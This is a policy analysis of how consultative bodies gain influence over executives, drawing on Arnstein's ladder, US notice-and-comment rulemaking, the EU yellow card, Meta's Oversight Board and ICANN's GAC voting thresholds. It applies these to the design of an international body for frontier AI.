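# How consultation gains influence over executive bodies, and what this means for frontier AI governance

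## What consultation is, and when it changes decisions

Consultation means asking people or governments for their views on a decision that someone else will make. International organisations rely on it heavily. Many of them admit nearly every state as a member but leave decisions to a much smaller body, because a board of fifteen can decide much faster than almost two hundred governments. All members can give their views in an assembly or an advisory committee, but in the basic form of this arrangement the smaller body is not obliged to take those views into account.

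Stewart (2014), a law professor, argued in *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance* that global regulatory bodies systematically give more weight to powerful states and well-organised economic actors than to weakly organised groups and vulnerable individuals. He called this "disregard" and attributed it to the structure of the bodies. He thought that giving the neglected groups a vote was often unpromising, because powerful members do not want to share authority, a wider vote may make the body worse at its job, and diffuse interests are hard to represent. He had people in mind more than governments, but the first two obstacles also face a small state that wants a seat on an executive, so better rules for consultation may be the most that such a state can get.

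The problem is acute for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Only a few states and companies, the capability-holders, can build these systems, and an international body for frontier AI could do little without them. Most other governments would at best be consulted. They can already speak in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but nothing they say there binds the capability-holders.

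### The basic terms

A consultative voice is a right to be heard before or after a decision, without a vote on it. The executive body is the smaller group that makes the decision. In *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, Fung (2006) describes a bargain in which officials keep their authority and power but commit themselves to receiving input. Tokenism is consultation that leaves the executive as free to ignore people's views as if it had never asked for them.

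Several rules can reduce that freedom:

- A duty to respond requires the executive to answer advice, usually by a deadline.
- Reason-giving requires it to state why it followed or rejected the advice.
- A rejection threshold fixes the share of the executive's votes needed to depart from advice.
- Under reverse consensus, a recommendation takes effect unless the whole executive agrees to reject it.
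- A suspensive veto is a power to hold up a decision for a time or send it back, but not to stop it for good.
- Mandatory reporting requires the executive to account for its acts to a wider body, at set times or after set events.

Stewart uses "accountability" more strictly than people often do, for arrangements in which an identifiable party can demand an account from a decision-maker, evaluate its conduct, and then impose a sanction or obtain some other remedy. By that standard, a yearly report to an assembly that can neither punish nor correct the executive is not accountability. He puts reason-giving and non-voting participation, along with transparency and reputational pressure, in a separate class of softer measures that may still work without a penalty.

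### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known account of empty consultation comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme of the 1960s that funded plans to renew poor neighbourhoods. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) sorts the ways officials involve residents into eight rungs, by how much power the residents have over the result. From the bottom up, she classed manipulation and therapy as non-participation; informing, consultation and placation as tokenism; and partnership, delegated power and citizen control as degrees of citizen power.

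Consultation is the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder and usually takes the form of attitude surveys, neighbourhood meetings and public hearings. Arnstein wrote that asking people what they think can be a legitimate step towards full participation. She called it a sham when officials offer nothing else, because residents then have no assurance that anyone will take their concerns into account. Officials still gain evidence that they went through the required motions. Placation, one rung up, covers committees that may advise at length while the powerful keep the right to judge the advice. A non-voting standing committee of governments would probably belong there.

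Arnstein's use of "tokenism" is broader than the definition above. She considers an advisory role token as long as somebody else keeps the right to decide. Under the narrower definition, non-binding advice is not token if the executive cannot easily ignore it, and most of the rules listed above are meant to produce such advice.

Critics have objected to the assumption that a higher rung on the ladder is better. Fung argues that the ladder combines a measure of influence with approval of it, when in some settings a consultative role suits the public better than full control. He cites the philosopher John Dewey's remark that the man who wears the shoe, not the shoemaker, knows best where it pinches. If that is the reason for involving people, they only need to complain. For example, a government may want to warn that a new AI testing rule will shut out its own firms without wanting to run the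 testing body. In *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, Tritter and McCallum similarly find that the ladder's sole emphasis on power limits the ways health services can involve patients and other users.

This is a good objection to the top of Arnstein's ladder, but a weaker one to what she said about consultation, the fourth rung. People who only want to report a problem still want someone to act on it, and she complained that consultation gives no assurance of this. She also didn't treat control as all or nothing, and remarked that nobody has absolute control, not even the President of the United States.

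A more serious limit here is that she drew her cases from three American federal programmes. She also meant the typology to be provocative, and admitted that neither the powerful nor the powerless are really single blocs. Governments differ from poor neighbourhoods in many ways, but her analysis still applies to an adviser who depends on the goodwill of the body that decides.

### A hearing, an answer and a changed outcome

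Three different things go under the name of consultation, and Arnstein's cases happen to illustrate each of them.

Officials in New Haven, Connecticut, held a large public meeting on a proposed Model Cities grant. Residents demanded to know why they had played no part in drafting the proposal, but they got little more than a hearing. The officials ran the meeting themselves and called for a show of hands on each component, asking, for instance, who favoured a health clinic.

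The city of Providence, Rhode Island, proposed six small playgrounds for a neighbourhood, four in the white half and two in the black half, although the halves were equal in size. Several black representatives pointed this out. An official replied with a long technical explanation of land costs that most people at the meeting did not understand, and the meeting endorsed the plan unchanged. Federal observers could see that the budget allowed fairer options. A duty to respond would have made no difference here, since the official did respond.

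Planners in Denver assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and were often the only people in the neighbourhood who would cash a welfare cheque. Planners and residents agreed to drop the education programme and set up credit institutions instead. Consultation changed the decision by correcting the planners' understanding of the problem, without any transfer of power.

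Rowe and Frewer's *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* defines consultation by the flow of information between the sponsor of an exercise and its participants. It suggests judging an exercise by how efficiently full and relevant information passes from the right sources to the right recipients. That is a sensible test of whether participants were heard, but an executive could easily collect every relevant view, consider them all carefully and then do exactly what it had planned.

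### What it costs to refuse

Once the Denver planners understood the facts, they wanted the same thing as the residents. The harder case is an executive that understands the advice but would rather not follow it. The model below, created for this report, uses invented numbers to illustrate when such an executive gives way.

Let A be what it costs the executive to accommodate the advice. Refusing has a cost too, in three parts. E is the cost of explaining the refusal. D is the cost of each month of delay and t is the number of months, so delay costs D × t. Finally, p is the chance that somebody overturns the refusal and L is the loss to the executive if that happens, so the expected loss is p × L. The executive refuses when

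A > E + D × t + p × L

Suppose an AI safety body is about to adopt a testing standard, and the consulted states ask it to run every test in twenty languages instead of only in English. The executive estimates the burden of doing this at 10 units, where a unit combines money, staff time and political trouble. A written explanation is a burden of 1 unit, and each month of delay is a burden of 2.

| Rules in force | Cost of refusing | Cost of accommodating | Result |
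|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | Refuses |
| Duty to explain | 1 | 10 | Refuses |
| Duty to explain, three-month delay | 1 + 6 = 7 | 10 | Refuses |
| Duty to explain, six-month delay | 1 + 12 = 13 | 10 | Accommodates |
| Duty to explain, three-month delay, one-in-five chance of a reversal that costs 20 | 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 | 10 | Accommodates |

The duty to explain doesn't change the decision by itself in this example, because it can only change decisions in which the executive would lose less than 1 unit by accommodating the consulted body. With the duty in place, delay starts to affect the decision at four and a half months. The last row shows that two modest rules together can have the same effect as one strong rule.

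E covers more than drafting time. It is low for an executive that can state a respectable reason, and higher for one that must either publish an embarrassing real reason or invent another. Delay hurts only an executive in a hurry, and p is zero unless a court, assembly or funder can reverse the decision.

There is evidence for the delay term. Under the European Union's consultation procedure, the Council of ministers had to ask the European Parliament for an opinion but did not have to follow it. Kardasheva (2009), in *The Power to Delay*, examined all 925 proposals that completed this procedure between May 1999 and April 2007, and found that the Parliament could substantially influence the results through its power to delay proposals. Its influence depended on the European Commission's support, the type of issue, and whether the Parliament could link its opinion to other proposals on which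 it shared the final decision.

Parties with no formal rights can sometimes impose such costs themselves. Arnstein describes how Philadelphia's officials called a hasty meeting of community leaders and asked them to endorse a Model Cities application of more than 400 pages. A community spokesman threatened a neighbourhood protest against the application unless residents got a couple of weeks to review it. The officials agreed, presumably because a short wait would do little harm and a protest might have lost them the grant. The residents used the time to rewrite the section on their role, and the city submitted their text word for word. That text gave their organisation five of eleven seats on the policy committee and the right to review every plan before it went to the city council.

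Such leverage is rare. Arnstein counted only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities that had reached a significant degree of power-sharing, and in all but one of those, angry demands from residents had brought it about. A small state facing the capability-holders may have nothing comparable to threaten, which is a reason to write consequences for refusal into the rules.

The model simplifies a good deal. It treats the executive as one person with one set of costs, and it takes A as fixed, although information can lower A, as it did in Denver. It also leaves out harm to third parties, which delay can cause when the decision is an urgent safety measure.

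A rejection threshold changes how many members of the executive must favour refusing advice, and need not make refusal any more burdensome for them. Suppose nine members of a fifteen-member board want to refuse a piece of advice and six want to accept it. If a simple majority of eight can reject the advice, the board rejects it. If rejection takes two thirds, or ten votes, the nine fall short, although no member's view has changed. Under reverse consensus, all fifteen must agree to reject the advice, so a single member can save it. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the internet's domain names, applies a threshold of this general kind to advice from governments on its Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC).

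A threshold for rejecting advice gives no protection against a united executive, since fifteen votes out of fifteen satisfy any threshold. When the vote to reject falls short, the threshold matters a lot if the advice takes effect, or at least blocks the executive's own plan, but very little if the executive can leave the matter open.

### Why acceptance rates mislead

The share of an advisory body's recommendations that the executive adopts is a misleading measure of the body's influence. Influence is a causal relation between what an actor wants and what happens, and an acceptance rate shows only that the two match. Dür (2008) explains the problems with such figures in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*. He writes about lobby groups, but the same problems apply to governments that give advice.

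The rate can overstate influence. Some advice asks for what the executive already intended to do, and a committee that gave only such advice would score 100% with no influence. Advisers can also ask for less than they want. In the example above, states that expect to lose on twenty languages might ask for two, win, and record a success. A researcher who compares the request with the outcome will not see the demand that the states never made. Interviews may not reveal it either because, as Dür notes, they tend to uncover the positions that actors take, possibly for strategic reasons, which can differ from their underlying preferences.

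The rate can also understate influence. An executive that expects trouble may adjust its draft before anyone has commented. In Dür's example, the European Commission is likely to anticipate how farm lobbies will react to any proposal for farm policy reform, so the lobbies may have a great deal of influence with very little visible lobbying. An adviser may also fail to get the outcome it wanted but still have prevented a worse one, if others were pushing the opposite way. Issues also differ in importance, and Dür would call an actor that wins on only 20% of issues quite influential if those are the ones it cares about most.

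An analysis of the 1992 climate convention measured influence by comparing negotiators in pairs to see whose position was closer to the final text. Oddly, it found that the United States had substantially less influence than the European Union and Japan, and only slightly more than the oil-exporting countries. Dür suspects the method is at fault, because it measures how close actors ended up to the result rather than how far they moved it, and so penalises those with extreme positions.

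The alternatives also have faults. Researchers can trace a decision step by step, but they rarely find evidence for every link and so tend to underestimate influence. They can also ask the participants, who have reasons to exaggerate or play down their role. In European trade policy, for example, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complain about the other's influence. Dür recommends combining methods, but concedes that this takes more work and that the methods may give different results.

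The most useful way to judge an advisory body's influence is to compare the executive's draft before the advice with its decision afterwards, taking into account any reasons it gave. Even this misses concessions the executive made while drafting. Outsiders can make the comparison only if the executive publishes its drafts. If it publishes only the final text, they have little to go on besides the acceptance rate.

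## Duties to respond and give reasons

In the cost model above, a duty to explain a refusal had no effect on its own, but how the duty is drafted can change that. An executive is under far more pressure if it must answer a specific objection before it may act, and satisfy a judge that it has done so, than if it only has to send a letter.

### The parts of the duty

A single comment may trigger the duty to respond, or the advisers may first have to gather a minimum number of objections. A low threshold protects a lone objector but may leave the executive with many comments to answer. The executive can avoid the duty if it can choose a form of decision that needs no consultation.

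The deadline for a response may be a fixed date, or the executive may have to respond before it can act. An executive that misses a fixed date can often carry out its decision in the meantime, but one that must respond first delays its own plan by staying silent.

Rules also differ in what counts as an answer. The official in Providence who answered a complaint about playgrounds with a lecture on land costs would have satisfied any rule that required only a reply. A stricter rule would have required him to justify the unequal division of the playgrounds.

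Finally, someone has to check the executive's answer, and a bad answer has to have consequences. A court, the advisers themselves or the public may check it, though sometimes nobody does. A bad answer may embarrass the executive, require it to reconsider, or invalidate its decision.

The table compares the duty US federal agencies owe the public when they make rules, the duty the European Commission owes national parliaments, and the duty Meta has accepted towards its Oversight Board.

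| | US agencies | European Commission | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A significant comment on a proposed rule | Objections worth a third of national parliaments' votes | A recommendation from the Board |
| Deadline | No date, but the answer must come with the final rule | No date for the answer; parliaments have eight weeks to object | 60 days |
| What counts as an answer | A reasoned reply to the point | A review, and reasons for keeping, amending or withdrawing the proposal | A public statement of what Meta will do |
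| Who checks | Courts | Mainly the EU's legislators | The Board and the public |
| What follows a bad answer | A court can suspend or annul the rule | Political difficulty | Criticism |

### Courts as enforcers: rulemaking in the United States

US agencies make many of their binding rules under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes the usual steps. The agency publishes a proposed rule and invites anyone to comment. After considering the comments, it publishes a final rule and responds to the significant comments. To repeal the rule later, the agency has to go through the same steps. People who think an agency has broken the procedure can go to court.

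The duty to respond to comments comes mostly from judges. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the APA does not explicitly require agencies to respond, and that the lower courts developed the obligation.

One of the best-known statements of the duty to respond is the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Home Box Office, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). The Federal Communications Commission had restricted the programmes that cable operators and subscription television stations could sell to paying viewers, and fifteen consolidated cases challenged its orders. The court reasoned that an opportunity to comment is meaningless unless the agency responds to significant points. It considered a comment significant only if, were it true, it would bear on the agency's decision and call for a change in the proposed rule. An agency therefore owes no particular reply to someone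 who simply dislikes a proposal. The court struck down the restrictions on cable, partly because the agency had not shown that there was a problem for them to solve.

The Supreme Court took the duty for granted in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) intended to reject 23 states' plans for dealing with air pollution that drifts into other states, and proposed a single federal plan to bind all 23. According to *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a summary by the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI), courts suspended the rejections for 12 of the states. EPA issued the federal plan anyway and announced that it would apply unchanged to whichever states remained.

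Commenters had asked whether the emission controls in EPA's plan would still make sense with fewer states in it. The US Supreme Court voted five to four to put the plan on hold while the litigation continued. According to a summary of the ruling by Cooley PubCo (2024), a law firm's blog, EPA had not adequately explained to commenters why the same controls should still apply. EPA had said something relevant, but the majority did not think it answered the question. Justice Amy Coney Barrett and the three other dissenters worried that the decision would encourage courts to search for procedural faults. They also doubted that the comments had raised the point clearly enough to require an answer from EPA.

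A court can therefore strike down a rule because the agency replied inadequately to a few comments. The same blog describes another case, in which a court vacated a rule on share repurchases issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, partly because the agency had failed to respond to comments. In the cost model, courts raise p, the chance that somebody overturns a refusal, which gives agencies a reason to take detailed objections seriously even when they would rather not.

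### Whose comments change rules

Agencies publish both the proposal and the final rule, so researchers can compare them. In *Sweet-talking the fourth branch* (2006), Susan Webb Yackee examined 1,444 interest group comments on 40 rules and found that the groups' participation often changes the content of policy.

The benefits were uneven, though. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, but other commenters did not. The influence of business also rose with its share of the comments. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, cites a count of comments on 40 rules from four agencies in the same years, in which business interests sent 57%, governments 19%, and everyone else 22%.

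The duty to respond may itself contribute to the imbalance. Courts require agencies to answer comments that make a detailed and relevant point, and these are expensive to write. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* reports on a study by Wagner, Barnes and Peters of 90 EPA rules on toxic substances. Regulated firms submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments that the agency had to answer, and they also dominated the informal meetings with officials.

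Newer work is a little more encouraging about who can influence rules. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, describes research by Maraam Dwidar, who found that agencies do change rules in response to comments, especially comments from coalitions whose members represent different kinds of people. It also describes research by Rachel Augustine Potter, who found that agencies under pressure from interest groups propose complicated rules and keep the rulemaking period short to reduce opportunities for opposition.

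These studies support the claim that comments can matter, but they do not isolate the effect of the duty to answer, because every agency in them was under the same duty. Business may also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the courts: it often has technical facts that the agency lacks, and the agency may have favoured its position on some rules from the start. The two Yackee papers also cover rules that are at least twenty-five years old. The safest conclusion is that an enforceable duty helps those who can write the sort of comment a court would recognise.

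### Escape by exemption

Courts enforce the duty only when it applies, and the APA exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, agency management, and public loans, grants, benefits and contracts. It also exempts interpretive rules, statements of policy and rules of internal procedure. In addition, the statute lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause" when the ordinary procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" (Congressional Research Service, *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, 2025).

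Agencies would struggle without some exemption of this kind. If an accident shows that an air safety rule is dangerous, the agency should not have to wait months to change it. The essay in The Regulatory Review goes further, arguing that the government could act fast enough to prevent a new great depression because it faced no mandatory procedures or judicial review. American courts have mostly treated good cause as an emergency measure and read it narrowly.

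Agencies in a hurry often issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, without a prior proposal, and invites comments afterwards. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, reviewed 116 major interim final rules issued between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies cited good cause for skipping the proposal in 82 cases. They asked for comments on 115 of the rules and received some on 109, but followed only 52 with a later final rule, which is where an agency would normally answer. In 49 of those 52, they documented how they had considered the comments. Many of the 116 were pandemic measures, and some of these probably ended before anybody needed a permanent version. Even so, an agency has much less reason to reply once its rule is in force.

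The second Trump administration has used the exemptions in new ways. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Access Denied* (2025), a fact sheet from an advocacy group, counted 591 final rules from six agencies between 20 January and 31 July 2025. For 182, or about 31%, the agencies bypassed standard notice and comment. They cited good cause in nearly two thirds of those cases and gave no reason in a quarter. For more than half of the 182, the agencies did not accept comments even afterwards.

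These figures do not show that agencies skipped comment more often than before. A federal audit in 2012 found that they had issued about 44% of non-major rules without a proposal between 2003 and 2010, and many such rules are routine. The clearer change is in the kinds of decision that agencies now exempt and the arguments they use:

- In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services dropped a policy, in place since 1971, of inviting comments on rules about grants and benefits even though the APA did not require it. The department said that such extra obligations impose costs and impede its flexibility.
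- In December 2025 the Department of Justice used the exemption for grants to change its interpretation of a civil rights law. Its rule removed liability for policies that have a discriminatory effect without a discriminatory intent, and it took no comments before or after.
- In April 2025 the Department of Energy repealed a limit on the flow of water from shower heads and gave no explanation beyond compliance with a presidential order. Few people would have noticed, since virtually all shower heads already met the old standard.
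- In October 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to forgo comment when they repeal "facially unlawful" regulations, as the National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025) reports. Hart-Curran and Kranz object that this lets an agency decide for itself what is unlawful. They add that few agencies have used the argument so far.

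Judges have stopped some attempts to avoid consultation. In 2026 a federal district court set aside parts of a rule that would have made many people lose their appeals against deportation as a matter of course. The government had argued that it did not need to consult because the changes were procedural and fell under the foreign affairs exemption. The court thought the government's reading of that exemption would cover essentially any immigration rule. The government has appealed.

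In other cases, courts ruled too late to provide a remedy. In July 2025, EPA issued an interim rule that gave oil and gas companies more time to cut methane emissions, and environmental groups challenged its claim of good cause. EPA took comments while the rule was in force and issued a final version in December. The court then dismissed the challenge as moot. In July 2026, the D.C. Circuit also dismissed a challenge to a rule on iron and steel plants as moot. It reasoned that even if EPA had lacked good cause, the court could offer no meaningful relief once the agency had taken comments and issued a final rule.

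An agency that issues an interim rule without first consulting faces almost no penalty if it completes the consultation procedure before a court decides the case. Opponents can still challenge the final rule, but they can't recover the months in which the interim rule applied. Emergency exemptions from the procedure would be safer if an emergency rule expired on a fixed date unless the agency had answered the comments by then. An AI safety body would also need emergency powers, and its founders would have to decide what happens to a measure after the emergency.

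### A collective trigger: the EU's yellow card

The European Commission proposes most EU legislation, and the member states' governments and the European Parliament then decide on it. National parliaments have no vote in this process, but since 2009 they have had the right to object to a proposal only on the ground of subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only when its member states cannot achieve the aim well enough alone. Officially, a parliament cannot use this procedure just because it thinks a proposal is bad policy.

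The procedure opens when the Commission sends the parliaments its proposal. They then have eight weeks to submit a "reasoned opinion". The Commission states this deadline in its covering letters, such as *Transmission pursuant to Protocol (No 2)* (European Commission, 2025). Each country has two votes, one for each chamber if its parliament has two. The 27 member states have 54 votes in total, and objections worth a third of them (18) trigger a "yellow card". For proposals on police and criminal justice, a quarter is enough. The Commission must then review its proposal. It may keep, amend or withdraw it, but it must give reasons.

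An orange card requires a majority of the votes. If the Commission still wants to keep its proposal, it must justify it to the governments and the European Parliament, and either can reject it at that stage. The European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) counted 577 reasoned opinions since 2009, but only three yellow cards and no orange ones.

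The first card, in 2012, concerned a proposal on the right to strike. A report from the time, *EU: more than one in three national Parliaments rejects the European Commission's proposal*, listed objections from chambers in 12 member states. The Commission denied any breach of subsidiarity but withdrew the proposal, saying it lacked political support.

The second card came in 2013, against a plan for a European Public Prosecutor's Office. The Commission kept the plan, and in 2017 a group of 20 member states went ahead without the others. The third came in 2016, when parliaments in 11 member states sent 14 reasoned opinions against new rules on workers sent by their employers to another EU country. The Commission kept that proposal too, and it became law in 2018. The European Parliament concluded that the third card had no effect.

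The voting rules for each proposal may explain these outcomes better than the cards do. The strike proposal needed the agreement of every government, so opposition in 12 parliaments made it very unlikely to pass. The prosecutor's office also needed unanimity, but the treaties allowed a smaller group to proceed if that failed. The law on posted workers needed only a qualified majority, which its opponents could not prevent. With only three cases, this is no more than a plausible pattern, but it suggests that the card had the most effect where the objectors' governments could already block the proposal.

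Below the threshold, national parliaments get answers but few visible changes. The Commission replies to every opinion. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on Principles of subsidiarity* (2026), it also gives a joint and comprehensive reply once the objections reach seven votes. The European Parliament nevertheless found little evidence that the Commission significantly alters its proposals in response to reasoned opinions. The Commission argues that the governments and the European Parliament may be able to take up the objections more effectively when they amend the text. If so, comparing the Commission's drafts would miss some of the national parliaments' influence.

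National parliaments have eight weeks to study a proposal, agree on an objection and find allies. An association of their EU committees has asked for ten weeks and a "yellow card" threshold of a quarter, and the European Parliament would give them twelve weeks. Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change* reports that the Commission thinks the threshold should stay where it is. Parliaments are still interested in giving their views, and sent the Commission 453 opinions of all kinds in 2025, many of them on the EU's next long-term budget, according to The Brussels Times' *EU parliaments submit record opinions as subsidiarity debate intensifies in 2025*.

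A collective trigger is meant to reserve the executive's attention for widely shared concerns, but the EU's trigger is so hard to reach that it adds almost nothing to the replies the Commission already gives as a habit. It also does little for a single country with an unusual problem, even though that country may have an objection nobody else has thought of.

### A company's own promise: Meta and its Oversight Board

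Meta's Oversight Board began work in 2020 as an outside body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless complying would break the law. Its recommendations about wider policy are not binding, but Meta has promised to answer them publicly within 60 days, extended from an original 30.

Meta and the Board both track what happens to the Board's recommendations. Meta classifies its responses by whether it will implement a recommendation in full or in part, is still assessing it, already does what the Board asks, or will take no further action. The Board makes its own assessment, and distinguishes changes it can confirm using published information from those that Meta only reports. This distinction is useful because a company that already does what the Board asks has not changed anything, and a company that claims to do so without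 evidence may not be doing it.

Late in 2025 the Board said that Meta had implemented or was working on roughly three quarters of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. Like any acceptance rate, this figure is a poor measure of influence.

In December 2022 the Board reviewed cross-check, a programme that gave posts by celebrities, politicians and other prominent users extra review before Meta removed them, and made 32 recommendations. Meta and the Board agreed to extend the deadline for a response to 90 days, and Meta answered in March 2023. It promised to implement 11 recommendations in full and 15 in part, and to continue assessing one. It said it would take no further action on the other five. Outsiders could see exactly which recommendations Meta had turned down, but not whether it would have made some of the changes anyway.

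Meta's promise to respond covers only what the Oversight Board recommends. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on hateful speech. In April, the Board complained that Meta had acted hastily and outside its regular procedure. The Board could recommend that Meta examine how the changes affected human rights, and Meta would have to respond, but the policy was already in force.

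No court enforces Meta's duty to answer the Board's recommendations, and Meta pays for the Board through a trust. Meta probably keeps its promise to respond because ignoring the Board would defeat the purpose of creating it. That motive could be enough for years, but it depends on the company still wanting to look accountable.

### When reasons turn into boilerplate

The main objection to all these duties is that an executive soon learns to write reasons that would fit any decision. The good-cause statements of American agencies provide some evidence for this. Of the 82 major interim rules that cited good cause, 75 claimed that ordinary procedure would be contrary to the public interest and 53 that it would be impracticable, and many claimed both. GAO observes that agencies tend not to distinguish precisely between the statutory grounds. This can happen without bad faith, because officials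 with hundreds of comments to answer will reuse old paragraphs, and lawyers who expect a lawsuit will remove specific claims that could be proved wrong.

Defenders of reason-giving reply that even a poor explanation creates a record that others can use later. The American dispute over coke ovens, which bake coal for steelmaking, illustrates this. In July 2025 EPA delayed the emission standards for these plants without first taking public comment, saying the deadlines were infeasible. That autumn it withdrew the delay because it no longer believed that companies faced significant immediate difficulties. In November President Trump nevertheless exempted all the plants for two years, calling the necessary technology unproven.

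The law allows such an exemption only if the technology is not available and national security requires it. Environmental groups have sued, and EPA's own published statement contradicts the government's position. Hart-Curran and Kranz suggest that ordinary notice and comment might have produced a single reasoned decision instead of these reversals. The administration argues that courts essentially cannot review the president's decision. If it is right, the contradiction may never affect the outcome in court. The exemption remains in effect while the case continues.

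Whether a duty to give reasons produces more than stock phrases depends mainly on what the executive has to answer and who will read the answer. "We considered the comments carefully and decided to proceed" could follow any objection. Suppose a government tells an AI safety body that its test misses dangerous answers in Swahili, and supplies examples. If the body replies that the test catches them, the government can rerun the examples to check. Requiring the executive to restate the objection and say which part it disputes makes stock phrases harder to use, although it can't make the executive change its mind.

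Someone with some power must also read the record while the decision can still change. American courts can do this if the challenge reaches them in time. National parliaments can pass their objections to the EU's legislators, who can amend the text or vote it down. Meta's Oversight Board has to rely mostly on the press and on the company's concern for its reputation.

An international body for frontier AI would probably have no court above it. Its written reasons could still help a legislature deciding whether to renew the body's funding, or a government that returns a year later with the evidence the executive had said was missing. But an executive willing to tolerate criticism could publish an honest, specific refusal and go ahead anyway.

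## Rules that make advice hard to reject

An executive body that can tolerate criticism may still lack the votes to reject advice if rejection requires more than a simple majority. ICANN has had such a rule for advice from governments since 2016.

ICANN decides which top-level domains, such as .com or .africa, exist on the internet and who may run them. Its board has sixteen voting directors, who do not represent governments. Governments advise the board through the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), which also appoints a liaison to the board. Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers*, the liaison may attend board meetings, join the discussion and read the directors' papers, but has no vote.

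### From advice to final decision

Section 12.2(a) of the bylaws says that GAC advice on public policy "shall be duly taken into account". Digital Watch's *GAC discussions on issues related to ICANN accountability and new ICANN bylaws* describes two levels of duty. If the board acts against ordinary advice, which some governments may have opposed, it must inform the GAC and give reasons. Consensus advice, to which no member of the GAC formally objected, has stronger protection:

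1. The GAC sends the board its advice with a rationale, and confirms that no member formally objected.
2. If the board decides to act against the advice, it tells the GAC and explains why.
3. The board can reject the advice only by a vote of "no less than 60% of the Board".
4. The GAC and the board then have to negotiate in good faith, and without needless delay, over a solution that both can accept.
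5. If they can't find one, the board may go ahead, but its final decision must state why it did not follow the advice.

None of these steps has a fixed deadline. The board can start the talks before it votes, as it did in a 2024 dispute over auctions. In that dispute, ICANN described the core of the process as the board's duty to notify the GAC when it acts inconsistently with the GAC's advice and to explain why.

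### Nine, ten or eleven votes

When all sixteen directors attend, rejecting consensus advice takes only one more vote than an ordinary decision. An ordinary decision needs a simple majority of nine, while rejecting the advice needs 60 percent, which is 9.6 and so means ten votes. A two-thirds rule would require eleven.

The gap can be wider when directors are absent. A meeting needs only a majority of the directors in office, and an ordinary decision needs only a majority of those present, so nine directors could meet and pass a resolution with five votes. The 60% threshold, however, applies to "the Board", which most naturally means all sixteen directors.

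| Directors present | Votes needed for an ordinary decision | Votes needed to reject consensus advice |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 | 10 |
| 12 | 7 | 10 |
| 9 | 5 | 10, so they cannot reject it |

On the more natural reading, the 60% applies to all sixteen directors, so seven can prevent rejection by not voting for it. A director who abstains or is absent therefore helps the GAC as much as one who votes for its advice. If the 60% applied only to the directors present, six votes out of nine would be enough to reject the advice.

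The board doesn't have to carry out advice that it has failed to reject, but it can't properly go ahead with a plan that contradicts that advice.

### How ICANN arrived at 60%

Until 2016, a simple majority of the board could decide not to follow GAC advice. ICANN's *Proposed Bylaws Amendments* (2014), which the board published that August, would have required two thirds of all directors eligible to vote on the matter. A joint working group of the board and the GAC had recommended this threshold. It matched the one for rejecting policy recommendations from the two ICANN groups that make policy for country domains and for generic domains such as .com.

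DotConnectAfrica Trust (DCA) argued against the amendment in *DCA Trust Strongly Urges ICANN Board Not to Adopt the Proposed Amendment* (CircleID, 2014). DCA had reason to dislike GAC advice, because the board had followed it a year earlier in refusing DCA's application for .africa. The board already had to seek a mutually acceptable solution when it departed from GAC advice, which it did not have to do for any other adviser. An opinion piece in The Daily Signal was therefore not quite right when it objected that the amendment would give governments a privileged position they did not have at ICANN. The board did not adopt the amendment.

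The question came up again when the United States government prepared to give up its formal oversight of ICANN's technical functions and insisted that the change should not significantly expand the role of governments in ICANN's decisions. A working group from ICANN's community, the CCWG-Accountability, drafted new rules and tested them against hypothetical crises. Its *Annex 11* (2016) describes Stress Test 18, in which the GAC switches from consensus to majority vote when adopting advice. The board would then have to negotiate with the GAC even over advice that many governments opposed, and might end up arbitrating between governments. The scenario was plausible because some governments had said they wanted to drop the consensus rule, and a simple majority of the GAC could do so.

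The working group considered several solutions:

- Brazil proposed that the board should need more than two thirds to reject consensus advice, and that each advisory committee should define consensus for itself.
- Denmark and a group of European governments proposed a two-thirds threshold for advice without any formal objection, and a simple majority for advice opposed by only a very small minority.
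- A compromise in November 2015 would have let a simple majority of the board reject any advice that enjoyed broad support and no significant objection.

None of them won enough support. The group settled on 60% in February 2016, with consensus defined as "general agreement in the absence of any formal objection". The new bylaws took effect that October.

On a full board of sixteen, the change from two thirds to 60% lowered the requirement by one vote, from eleven to ten. It may raise the requirement when directors have conflicts of interest. If three directors cannot vote, two thirds of the eligible directors, as the 2014 text proposed, would be nine, while 60% of the whole board would still be ten.

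The definition of consensus probably mattered more than the 60% threshold. If a single government formally objects, the GAC loses both the 60% rule and its right to negotiations. The GAC may regulate how members raise objections, for instance by stopping one country from maintaining an objection that no other country will join, but it can't obtain these protections by majority vote. Almost two hundred governments with unequal staff find it hard to reach a common position, so the consensus requirement limits how often the rule applies.

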